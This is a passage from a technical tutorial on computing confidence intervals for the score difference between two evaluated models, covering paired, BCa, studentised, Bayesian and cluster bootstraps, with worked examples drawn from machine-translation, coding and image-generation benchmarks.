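Koehn tested the method on systems that translated from different languages into English, and treated their scores on 30,000 sentences as their true scores. Koehn then split the sentences into small test sets. With 300 sentences per set, the single-system interval contained the 30,000-sentence score in 97 of 100 test sets. The paired comparison of the Spanish and Danish systems, which were 2.0 BLEU points apart, favoured the Spanish system at the 95% level in 65 of 100 test sets. For the Portuguese and Danish systems, which were only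 0.5 points apart, it favoured one system at that level in 13 test sets, and in one of those it favoured the wrong system.

Koehn also compared nine pairs of systems at several test-set sizes. Among 394 conclusions with a win rate between 95% and 97.9%, 98% were correct. This is encouraging, but it does not measure coverage. Eight of the nine pairs were at least 1.5 BLEU points apart, so correct conclusions were already likely. The success rate would be lower for nearly equal systems.

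How Koehn chose sentences also affected the result. The Spanish system's score ranged from 21% to 37% across blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27% to 31% across sets spread through the corpus. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style, so they are not independent, just as DROP's questions about a single passage are not.

The same approach applies to other metrics. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) recomputed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on each shared resample of examples. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) did the same with every metric for its seven report-writing models, using 1,000 shared resamples of 1,755 X-ray cases. One of those metrics, the F1 score, is computed from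 pooled counts, like BLEU. It combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

### The number of resamples

The number of resamples matters most when an endpoint is near a threshold. In the running example, about 2.2% of all possible paired resamples have a delta of zero or less, just under the 2.5% that would put the lower limit at zero. With B = 1,000, roughly one seed in five gives a lower limit of 0 instead of 0.5. With B = 10,000, only one or two seeds in a hundred do. An evaluator should fix the seed in advance and use at least 10,000 resamples if an endpoint is close to zero.

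The standard deviation of the saved deltas is already the standard error, so dividing it by √B is a mistake. With 10,000 resamples, the division would turn 3.4 points into 0.03. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* includes this division in its printed formula, but evidently not in its tables. One reported standard error is 2.47 points. To get that value from the formula with 1,000 resamples, the resampled scores would need a standard deviation of 78 points, which is impossible for a percentage.

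### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The endpoints of the percentile interval come directly from the sorted deltas. The interval works well when the deltas are roughly symmetric around the observed value and their spread does not depend much on the true value. Other bootstrap intervals use the same resamples but are designed to correct for cases where these conditions don't hold.

The BCa interval (short for bias-corrected and accelerated) moves the two percentiles. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes its two corrections. The bias correction $z_0$ depends on the share of resampled values below the observed one, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration a measures skewness, which the program estimates by leaving out one target at a time and recomputing the metric. Instead of the 2.5th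 percentile, BCa uses the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a\,(z_0-1.96)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The upper percentile has +1.96 in place of −1.96. In the running example, both corrections are about 0.0025. BCa uses approximately the 2.6th and 97.6th percentiles, and the interval remains 0.5 to 13.5 points.

The studentised interval, also known as the bootstrap-t, allows for uncertainty in the standard error itself. Let δ be the observed delta and SE its standard error. For each resample, the program computes a delta δ* and a standard error SE*, and saves

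$$t^*=\frac{\delta^*-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}^*}$$

The interval runs from δ − t*₀.₉₇₅ SE to δ − t*₀.₀₂₅ SE, where t*₀.₉₇₅ and t*₀.₀₂₅ are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the saved t* values. The upper percentile sets the lower limit because how far resampled deltas exceed the observed delta indicates how far the observed delta may exceed the true one. In the running example, the endpoints differ from those of the normal interval by only about a tenth of a point.

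Studentising is easy for a mean, since SE* comes from the usual formula. BLEU has no such formula, so each resample needs its own smaller bootstrap. With 10,000 outer and 100 inner resamples, the program computes the metric a million times for each model. The method also fails when all the differences in a resample are equal, because SE* is then zero.

The percentile interval is adequate for several hundred right-or-wrong scores. BCa is a reasonable default for skewed scores, such as running times, or for a metric with noticeable bias. The evalci library offers both through SciPy. A large difference between the two intervals is a reason to check the data for a few extreme targets.

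### Few targets

Suppose the method and a baseline answer the same 20 prompts. They get the same result on 16, and only the method succeeds on the other four. The method scores 20 points higher, with a paired percentile interval of 5 to 40 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's exact test, however, gives a P value of 0.125, because four fair coin flips all land on the same side one time in eight. An evaluator who looked only at the interval might therefore conclude that the method is better on weak evidence.

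The bootstrap is overconfident because the data contain no prompt on which only the baseline succeeded. No resample can contain one either, so no resampled delta is negative. BCa uses the same resamples and also has a lower limit of 5 points. The normal formula does no better, with an interval of 2 to 38 points that also excludes zero.

If the models agree on every prompt, the paired interval shrinks to a single point. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which compares the ordinary bootstrap and Student's t intervals in simulations with 8 to 64 observations, notes that both can collapse to exactly zero when every observed difference is zero. The models may still differ on other prompts. If they differed on 5% of all prompts, a random set of 20 would show no difference 36% of the time.

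Suppose that, over all prompts like those in the running example, only the method succeeds on 15% and only the baseline on 8%, so the true delta is 7 points. A sample of ten prompts has a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of including none that only the method solves. Every resampled delta is then zero or negative, and the interval misses the true value. The interval can also miss in less common ways, so the 95% paired percentile interval has a total coverage of about 77%. With three prompts, coverage falls to 38%.

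Bowyer and colleagues simulated a wide range of comparisons between two models. They drew each model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, along with a correlation that was usually positive. For every question, they drew two normally distributed numbers with that correlation, shifted so that each model had the intended chance of a positive number, which counted as a correct answer. They used 100 settings, with 200 simulated datasets for each at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. When there were few questions, all the non-Bayesian paired intervals fell far short of their intended coverage, including the bootstrap, even with 10,000 resamples.

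Their alternative is a Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains the true delta with 95% probability given the data and a prior distribution. The prior describes which accuracies and correlations are plausible before the evaluator sees any results. Their paired version works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior.
2. Give each combination a weight equal to the probability that it would produce the four observed counts: both right, only the method right, only the baseline right and neither right.
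3. Draw from these combinations again, in proportion to their weights.
4. Subtract the accuracies in each draw and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Unlike the bootstrap, this procedure allows for outcomes missing from the data. If the baseline never succeeded where the other model failed in 20 prompts, the prior still gives some weight to a population in which it sometimes does. The procedure also gives the probability that one model is better, which a confidence interval cannot provide.

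Bowyer and colleagues consider an unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable and simpler substitute. It treats each model's accuracy as a draw from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. In the 20-prompt example, if the method has 14 right answers and the baseline 10, the interval runs from roughly −10 to 45 points. The prior matters less as the data grow, and in the 200-prompt example the interval runs from about −2.7 to 16.6 points, nearly the same as the unpaired bootstrap interval.

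The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, since they draw the true accuracies from the same prior that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated them with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally matched or outperformed the paired formula. The simulated models also differ more in accuracy than most real competitors do, because two accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are 33 points apart on average. When the two true accuracies were equal, the Bayesian and formula intervals had very similar coverage. This is weak evidence for the formula, because an interval that has collapsed to zero still contains a true delta of exactly zero.

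At 200 prompts, the paired Bayesian procedure needs far more than 10,000 draws to give stable endpoints, because the data rule out most of the prior and well under 1% of the initial draws have much weight. The bootstrap and the formula already work well at that size, so the Bayesian method is most useful for a few dozen prompts or fewer.

Anglin proposes a smaller change to the bootstrap, adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling. In simulations of single proportions with 10 to 250 observations, the ordinary percentile bootstrap was among the least accurate methods, and this adjustment improved it. The analogous change for a paired delta would add one difference of +1 and one of −1, and the interval in the 20-prompt example would then include zero. Anglin's tests do not cover paired differences, so this version would need its own coverage check before use.

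### A published protocol with a small-sample rule

In their retrosynthesis benchmark, released in December 2025, Morgunov and Batista resample each model's outcomes on N target molecules 10,000 times and report the percentile interval. To compare two models, they bootstrap the per-molecule differences in the same way and call the difference significant if the 95% interval excludes zero. Their software flags an estimate as unreliable if N is below 30 or if there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures.

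Counting successes and failures can reveal problems that a minimum sample size would miss. On a set of 190 molecules, the model Syntheseus LocalRetro never ranked a reference route first, and the table lists its accuracy as 0.0%, with an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for proportions near 0% and 100%, would be 0% to 2.0%. The model ASKCOS found a reference route for 2 of 40 molecules with four-step routes. Its bootstrap interval is 0% to 12.5%, and its Wilson interval is 1.4% to 16.5%. Both results fail the five-success rule, although both samples have more than 30 molecules.

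A paired delta needs a similar check on the targets where only one model succeeded. Two models can each have dozens of successes and failures but differ on only four targets, with the same model succeeding on all four. Checking each model separately would not reveal this. In the running example, the counts are 30 and 16, both well above five.

One of the benchmark's test sets contains 160 molecules, with exactly 40 for each route length from two to five steps, but the bootstrap resamples all 160 together, so the mix of lengths varies from round to round. This variation has a noticeable effect for AiZynthFinder's default tree search, whose accuracy falls from 75% on two-step routes to 15% on five-step routes. Drawing 40 molecules separately within each length would reduce the standard error from 3.9 to 3.4 points. For a paired delta, the bootstrap would draw one list within each length and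 use it for both models.

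## How much pairing narrows the interval

In the running example, the paired interval is 13 points wide and the unpaired interval is 19. The ratio of the widths depends almost entirely on how correlated the two models' scores are across prompts.

### The covariance term

Let a and b be the two models' scores on a random target, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. The difference a − b deviates from its own mean by $(a-\mu_A)-(b-\mu_B)$. Squaring this deviation and averaging over targets gives the two variances minus twice the covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)=\mathrm{E}[(a-\mu_A)(b-\mu_B)]$. With n targets, the variance of the delta is therefore

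$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to score above their own averages on the same targets. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* points out that a bootstrap keeps this covariance only if it resamples each prompt's responses from all models together.

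For right-or-wrong scores, the covariance is the share of prompts that both models get right, minus the product of their accuracies. In the running example, both models are right on 0.45 of prompts. If their successes were unrelated, that share would be 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.318, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.318 = 0.132. The models' variances are 0.240 and 0.249, and subtracting twice the covariance reduces their sum from 0.489 to 0.225.

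The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by $\sigma_A\sigma_B$, which is 0.54 here. When the two variances are equal, the formulas simplify to

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n},\qquad \frac{\text{paired width}}{\text{unpaired width}}=\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Correlation | Paired width ÷ unpaired width | Targets per model for equal precision without sharing | Coverage of an unpaired 95% interval on matched data |
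|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.10 | 0.83 times as many | 92.6% |
| 0 | 1.00 | the same number | 95.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.4 times | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2 times | 99.4% |
| 0.54 (200 prompts) | 0.68 | 2.2 times | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 5 times | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 20 times | over 99.9% |

Pairing narrows the interval modestly at low correlations, but the effect grows quickly as the correlation nears 1. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 narrows the interval by 29%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 halves the interval's width.

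Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is 1/12, so the unpaired variance is 1/6, and the covariance is 1/24. Subtracting 2/24 from 1/6 gives a paired variance of 1/12, half the unpaired variance, as the table implies. Miller makes an arithmetic slip and gives 1/9, a reduction of a third. The slip also affects Miller's estimate that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. With the correct variance, the same formula gives 727.

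Another mistake is to apply the factor 1 − ρ to one model's variance instead of the sum of the two models' variances. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how easily this happens with standard sample-size calculators. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, a paired test needs 1,028 questions to detect the difference 80% of the time. Three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala compared return 736 questions per model for unpaired data. Multiplying that by 1 − ρ = 0.7 gives 515, about half the number needed.

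### What pairing changes and what it leaves alone

Both bootstraps estimate the same average difference, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means whatever the correlation between the two models' scores. In the running example, both sets of resampled deltas centre on 7 points. The two procedures differ only in their estimate of the error in that difference.

The gain in precision comes from giving both models the same prompts, which is a separate step from analysing the results as pairs. If each model had answered a different set of 200 prompts, the delta would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and no analysis could reduce it. Because both models answered the same prompts, the true standard error is about 3.4 points. An unpaired bootstrap would still give 4.9 because it counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*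 (2026) explains.

An interval that is too wide makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose the proportions in the running example held for the whole population of prompts, so that the true delta was 7 points. In repeated evaluations with 200 shared prompts, the paired interval would exclude zero about 55% of the time and the unpaired interval about 21% of the time.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) shows the same loss on real scores. It tested all 1,653 pairs among 58 language models twice, once with a paired test, which compares scores item by item, and once with an unpaired test, which ignores the matching. After correction for multiple comparisons, the paired test separated 54 pairs and the unpaired test separated none. Both are rank tests, which use the order of the scores instead of their averages, so the counts do not translate directly into interval widths.

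Miller and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* both recommend publishing the correlation along with the average scores. Together with the two models' own standard errors, it is enough to reconstruct the paired standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

With standard errors of 3.5 points for both models and a correlation of 0.54, this gives 3.4 points.

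### When pairing gains little

Prediction noise limits the correlation because it adds to both models' variances but not to their covariance when they generate independently. In the earlier example, a model had a 90% chance of success on half of the prompts and a 34% chance on the rest. If a second model has the same chance as the first on every prompt, the same prompts are hard for both, but the correlation between their single answers is only 0.0784/0.2356, or 0.33. Pairing then narrows the interval by 18%.

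Unequal accuracy also limits the correlation, because the better model must succeed on some prompts where the other fails. Kotawala gives the formula for the highest possible correlation between right-or-wrong scores. For accuracies of 60% and 53%, the maximum is 0.87, reached only if the better model solves every prompt that the other solves. A 60% model can have a correlation of 0.95 only with a model whose accuracy is within about 2.5 points of its own. For models at 50% and 90%, the maximum is 0.33, although a precise interval is rarely needed for a gap that large.

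*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how the gain from pairing shrinks as conditions become harder. It compared each image-recognition model's scores on original images with its scores on altered versions of them. With digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance, which reduces the standard error by about 40%. With the most extreme recaptured images, pairing reduced the standard error by less than 10%, because the models' scores on those images hardly varied and so could covary only a little with their scores on the originals.

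The two models may also find different targets hard. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several image generators and scored them with an automatic measure of human preference. The average score depended strongly on the prompt, but different generators did well or badly on different prompts. Large differences in difficulty therefore lead to a high correlation only if the models share them.

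Pairing should probably help most when an evaluator compares two versions of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same answer to a question that both get wrong. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics and between accurate models. For two related Llama models it was 97%. This evidence is indirect, because agreement on wrong answers is not the same as correlation between scores.

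*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) studied evaluations that combine a limited number of human scores with a larger number of automatic ones. Pairing still reduced the variance, but by less than it did with human scores alone. A paired analysis depends on the difference between two systems, and the automatic metrics usually tracked that difference less well than they tracked each system's human scores.

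A negative correlation between two models' scores makes the unpaired interval too narrow. Suppose a benchmark draws prompts at random from mathematics and law in equal proportions. One model answers 90% of the mathematics prompts and 30% of the law prompts correctly, and the other does the reverse. Both are 60% accurate overall, and their scores have a correlation of −0.375. A draw with extra mathematics prompts raises one mean and lowers the other, so the delta varies more than it would if prompts were drawn separately for each model. The correct paired interval is 17% wider than the unpaired one, whose coverage is only about 90%. The paired bootstrap is still the right choice for matched targets when it gives the wider interval.

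### Correlations between real models

Kotawala compared five open-weight language models of similar size on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons with results for every question. An unpaired test would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53 and a width factor of 0.68, nearly the same as in the running example. Across the comparisons, the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, which corresponds to width factors from 0.87 down to 0.43.

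MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU and has 12,032 questions. For the nine pairs of neighbours among its ten top-ranked models, the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and four were 0.90 or higher. Even so, four of the nine score gaps were too small for a paired test to detect reliably with that many questions, including the gap of 0.10 points between the two models with a correlation of 0.99.

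Wang looked for a pattern across many more models by computing the paired standard error for every pair on many benchmarks. On right-or-wrong benchmarks, a simple rule of thumb emerged:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B)\approx\mathrm{SE}(A)$$

The paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If both models' scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, this rule implies that 2σ²(1 − ρ) is about σ², so ρ is about 0.5.

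Wang assumes that both models have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and that u follows a beta distribution across questions with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy. This distribution puts many questions near the extremes. With p = 0.5, about 41% of questions have a success rate below 10% or above 90%. Each model's score has variance p(1 − p), and exactly half of it is data noise, which the models share and pairing removes. The other half is prediction noise, which remains for both models and adds up to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score.

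The value of 0.5 depends on the shape of that distribution. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be 1/3. Wang found that questions tend to split more sharply into easy and hard for more accurate models, which would raise the correlation.

The rule is convenient when a report publishes only single-model intervals, because the half-width of one model's interval roughly equals the half-width for a paired delta. Wang notes that the Llama 3 report gives 95% intervals of about ±7 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison would need a gap of about 10 points to be significant, while a paired one would need about 7 under the rule. This estimate is not a substitute for calculating the paired interval when results for individual problems are available.

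Wang gives these approximate figures, in percentage points, for a model that solves half of the HumanEval problems. "Averaged" means each model's score on a problem is averaged over many answers, which the next section covers.

| Analysis | Standard error of the delta | Difference needed for P < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

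Pairing and averaging give about the same gain here because data noise and prediction noise each make up about half of the variance.

Wang also applied the methods to two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, and were tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified during training. Run B scored higher than run A throughout, but A scored higher in many unpaired bootstrap resamples, so the result was inconclusive. With the paired bootstrap, the delta was 1.7 standard errors from zero, still short of the usual 1.96. When Wang also averaged each issue's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the figure rose to 3.5. Pairing had already removed most of the data noise, whose standard error was now about a sixth of the prediction noise's, so the remaining gain had to come from averaging.

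In February 2026, Wang's companion table listed 150 models on each of two software benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the typical standard error was 1.6 points for one model and 1.5 for a paired difference, close to the rule that the two are equal. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 2.2 and 1.9, which imply a correlation of about 0.6. One reason may be that 20% of the issues were not solved by any model. Wang suggests giving such issues a success rate of zero for every model. For a model that solves half of the 500 issues, this adjustment lowers the predicted paired standard error from 2.2 to 1.9 points.

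The rule fails when the correlation is far from 0.5. If two models guess at random on a multiple-choice test, their scores are uncorrelated and the paired standard error is √2 times that of one model. Wang saw noise close to this level on MMLU for models near chance. If two models have a correlation of 0.95, the paired standard error is only 0.32 times that of one model, so the rule would make the interval about three times too wide. Several of Kotawala's MMLU-Pro pairs are close to this. Wang's measurements also cover only right-or-wrong scores, and the plots that support the rule leave out pairs of models whose accuracies are far apart.

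### Comparing a model with itself

An evaluator can test the whole procedure by running the baseline a second time on the same targets and treating the second run as the method. The true delta is then zero. A paired 95% interval should exclude zero in about 5% of such comparisons. An unpaired interval should do so far less often, only about 0.6% of the time if the two runs have a correlation of 0.5.

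Kaplan (2026) used this check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a study of techniques that make language models cheaper to run. An unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7. The average difference between the runs was −0.05 points, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.08. The expected difference is zero even if the rating model is biased, because both runs come from the same distribution.

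One interval that contains zero is weak evidence that the procedure works, since a much too wide interval would also contain zero. A later study by the same author, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), repeated the check on 40 model configurations with three sets of questions about the models' behaviour. The paired intervals excluded zero in 2, 1 and 0 of the 40 cases. The total, 3 of 120, is below the expected 6, but if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would give 3 or fewer about 14% of the time.

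Confirming the 5% rate takes many comparisons. With 40, a correct paired procedure still has a 13% chance of never excluding zero, so finding no exclusions would not prove that the analysis was unpaired. About 60 comparisons are needed to bring that chance below 5%. A quicker way to check whether the matching was lost is to compute the paired and unpaired standard errors from the same two runs. If the paired one is no smaller, even though some targets are clearly easier for the model than others, the program has probably joined the wrong rows.

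If the paired interval excludes zero much more than 5% of the time, something may have changed between the runs, such as the judge or the software that runs the model. Kaplan's first study extended the check to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or rejects each piece. Strict speculative decoding leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged apart from rounding, so any real difference in quality indicates a fault in the program. The check found two such faults during development. In the final results, the interval contained zero for one model but ran from −0.27 to −0.01 for the other. A correct procedure will also occasionally produce an interval that excludes zero.

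The runs must use fresh random choices. If the model's settings make its output fully repeatable, every difference is zero and the check provides no information about the interval.

The check also cannot detect a missing correction for grouped targets. By Wang's formulas, the delta between two runs of the same model has no data noise, only prediction noise. If the model generates each answer independently, the differences are independent even for questions about the same passage. An ordinary bootstrap over questions would therefore pass the check on a reading test like DROP but give intervals that are too narrow for comparisons between two different models.

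## Several samples for each target

In the running example, each model answers each prompt once. Averaging several answers to the same prompt reduces the prediction noise, which pairing cannot remove. Many evaluators therefore collect K samples per target from each method, which gives each method NK scores over N targets. The K scores for one target are not independent, because they all depend on how hard that target is.

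### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of scores. Here, a group is one target with all its samples from both methods:

1. Match the two methods' results by target identifier.
2. Draw N targets at random, with replacement, and take all the samples of both methods for each one. A target that comes up twice counts twice.
3. Average each method's scores within each drawn target, and then across the drawn targets.
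4. Subtract the baseline's mean from the method's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B deltas.

Each system's average score on a target is the same in every round, so a program can compute it once. If the method gets prompt 3 right in three of four attempts and the baseline in one of four, the difference for that prompt is 0.5. The ordinary paired bootstrap then resamples the 200 differences. For a metric that is not a mean, such as F1, each round recomputes the metric on all the samples of the drawn targets.

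*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle long-term memories, resamples prompts in this way because several generations for one prompt are likely to fail for the same reason. The evalci library that Chandrahas describes provides the function `cluster_ci` for this. If later steps group the results by identifier, it is easy to merge two copies of a target into one large group by mistake. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) avoids this error by giving each drawn copy a new identifier.

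### The standard error with K samples

Let $\sigma_D^2$ be the paired data variance, which is the variance across targets of the expected difference between the methods. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the paired prediction variance, the sum of the two methods' variances between samples for the same target. Averaging K independent samples divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the expected difference on each target unchanged. The difference between the two averages on a random target therefore has variance $\sigma_D^2+\sigma_P^2/K$, and the mean over N independent targets has variance

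$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{delta})=\frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_P^2/K}{N}$$

Suppose two models each answer about half of 200 prompts correctly, so a single score has a variance of 0.25. For each model, 0.15 of this is data noise and 0.10 is prediction noise. The prediction variances add to $\sigma_P^2$ = 0.20. The models tend to score low on the same prompts, and their expected scores have a covariance of 0.125, so $\sigma_D^2$ = 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.05.

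With one sample per prompt, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. It falls to 0.022 with four samples and 0.018 with 16. With unlimited samples it would still be √(0.05/200), or 0.016, because these 200 prompts are only some of the prompts the evaluator could have used.

### Resampling within targets

A within-target bootstrap keeps all 200 targets in every round and redraws only the samples. For each target, it draws K times with replacement from the method's K samples, and does the same for the baseline. Only prediction noise varies between rounds, so the interval applies to these targets and not to new ones.

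The interval is also somewhat too narrow for that purpose. As in the earlier bootstrap of five scores, the standard error comes out too small, here by a factor of √((K − 1)/K). With four samples per prompt, the worked example gives 1.4 points instead of the correct 1.6. With two samples, the factor is 0.71, and with one sample the interval collapses to a point. More targets do not help, because the same shrinkage affects every target. A formula avoids the problem:

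$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{A,i}^2+s_{B,i}^2}{K}}$$

Here $s_{A,i}^2$ and $s_{B,i}^2$ are the two methods' sample variances on target i, computed with K − 1 in the denominator.

Some evaluators instead run the whole benchmark K times and take the standard deviation of the K overall scores. This estimates the prediction noise of a single run, but very imprecisely when K is small. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, where each question had a 50% chance of being answered correctly. The variance estimate based on the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate based on the results for each question.

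Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several evaluations whose error bars reflect only repeated runs on fixed tasks. OpenAI's system cards resample the attempts at each problem, which OpenAI notes "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI agents on machine-learning research, report the standard error across runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the spread of trials within each of its 89 tasks, and its published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals also allow for new tasks and different harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), and these intervals overlap for all 16 pairs, although overlap alone does not rule out a difference.

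### Resampling at both levels

A two-level bootstrap, also called hierarchical, first draws targets and then draws K samples with replacement within each drawn target. This seems more thorough, but it counts prediction noise twice. Drawing targets alone already captures all of it, and the second draw adds it again, reduced by the factor (K − 1)/K:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma_D^2+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_P^2}{K}\right]$$

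In the worked example, the two-level bootstrap gives a standard error of 2.6 points instead of 2.2 with four samples per target, and 1.9 instead of 1.8 with 16. The overestimate is largest when prediction noise dominates. With no data noise and many samples, the interval is √2 times as wide as it should be.

The job-search company Indeed compared these procedures on a simulated classifier with a true accuracy of 70%. It ran 2,000 trials, each with 200 inputs and five runs per input. The cluster bootstrap had 95.2% coverage and an average width of 5.9 points, while the two-level bootstrap had 98.9% coverage and an average width of 7.8 points. A third procedure drew inputs and then kept one of the five runs for each. Its intervals were 12.7 points wide and contained the true value in every trial, because their width reflected the variation of a single run per input, while the estimate averaged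 five. The simulated inputs were almost equally hard, which made the procedures differ more than they would on most real benchmarks.

Anglin describes the two-level bootstrap as more conservative because it reflects random variation in both the individuals sampled and the texts they wrote. The cluster bootstrap also reflects both, so this is not a reason to prefer two levels. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-level bootstrap on results grouped under 53 "runners", drawing runners first and then cases within each. The second draw adds little width to the interval if each runner has many cases.

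### Pooling all the samples

The simplest mistake is to put all of each method's NK scores in one column and run the unpaired bootstrap on the two columns. In the worked example, this gives a variance of 2 × 0.25/(200K) for the delta. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, that each procedure would typically produce for the same data.

| Bootstrap | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
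| Cluster, one list of targets (correct for new targets) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Cluster, separate list of targets for each method | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Pooled samples, paired by target and sample number | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Pooled samples, unpaired | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Two-level, one list of targets | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Within targets only | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The pooled unpaired bootstrap makes two errors that have opposite effects on the interval. Ignoring pairing widens it, and treating 16 answers to one prompt as answers to 16 different prompts narrows it.

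With one sample per prompt, only the first error is present, and the pooled interval is 41% too wide. The two errors cancel when 0.5/K = 0.05 + 0.20/K, which gives K = 6, and both standard errors are then 2.0 points. For larger K, the pooled interval is too narrow. At K = 16, its standard error is 1.25 points instead of 1.77, and a nominal 95% interval has about 83% coverage. At K = 100, coverage is about 46%, because the pooled standard error shrinks towards zero as K grows, while the correct one cannot fall below 1.6 points.

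### The GenEval error bars in the ORCA paper

GenEval tests whether an image generator follows its prompt, for example by drawing the right number of objects in the right colours. It has 553 prompts, and evaluators usually generate four images for each. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Vali Sanian et al., 2026) uses it to test a new way of training image generators. Its bootstrap resamples all 2,212 right-or-wrong results as if they were independent.

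The reported standard deviations are between 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points. For the best ORCA model, which scores 29.1%, the formula for 2,212 independent trials gives √(0.291 × 0.709/2212), or 0.97 points, which rounds to the published 1.0.

The trials are not independent, because some prompts are much harder than others. An ORCA model tested earlier in training scored 63.4% on prompts for a single object and 63.8% on colours, but 15.9% on counting, 7.3% on positions, 6.8% on giving each object the right colour and 6.1% on prompts for two objects. Its overall score of 27.2% is the unweighted average of these six categories.

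These differences alone imply a correlation of about 0.34 between two images for the same prompt. A cluster bootstrap that draws freely from all 553 prompts would give a standard error at least √(1 + 3 × 0.34), or 1.42, times the published one. If all four images for a prompt always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be twice the published one.

However, GenEval fixes the number of prompts in each category at between 80 and 100, so it makes more sense to draw prompts separately within each category. This removes the variation in the mix of categories that the pooled bootstrap includes. The standard error for the 27.2% model would then range from 0.8 points, if images for the same prompt were independent within a category, to 1.6 points, if they always agreed. The published figure of about 0.9 points is too small if the correlation within categories is above roughly 0.15.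 The correlation probably is that high, since prompts in the same category can also differ in difficulty.

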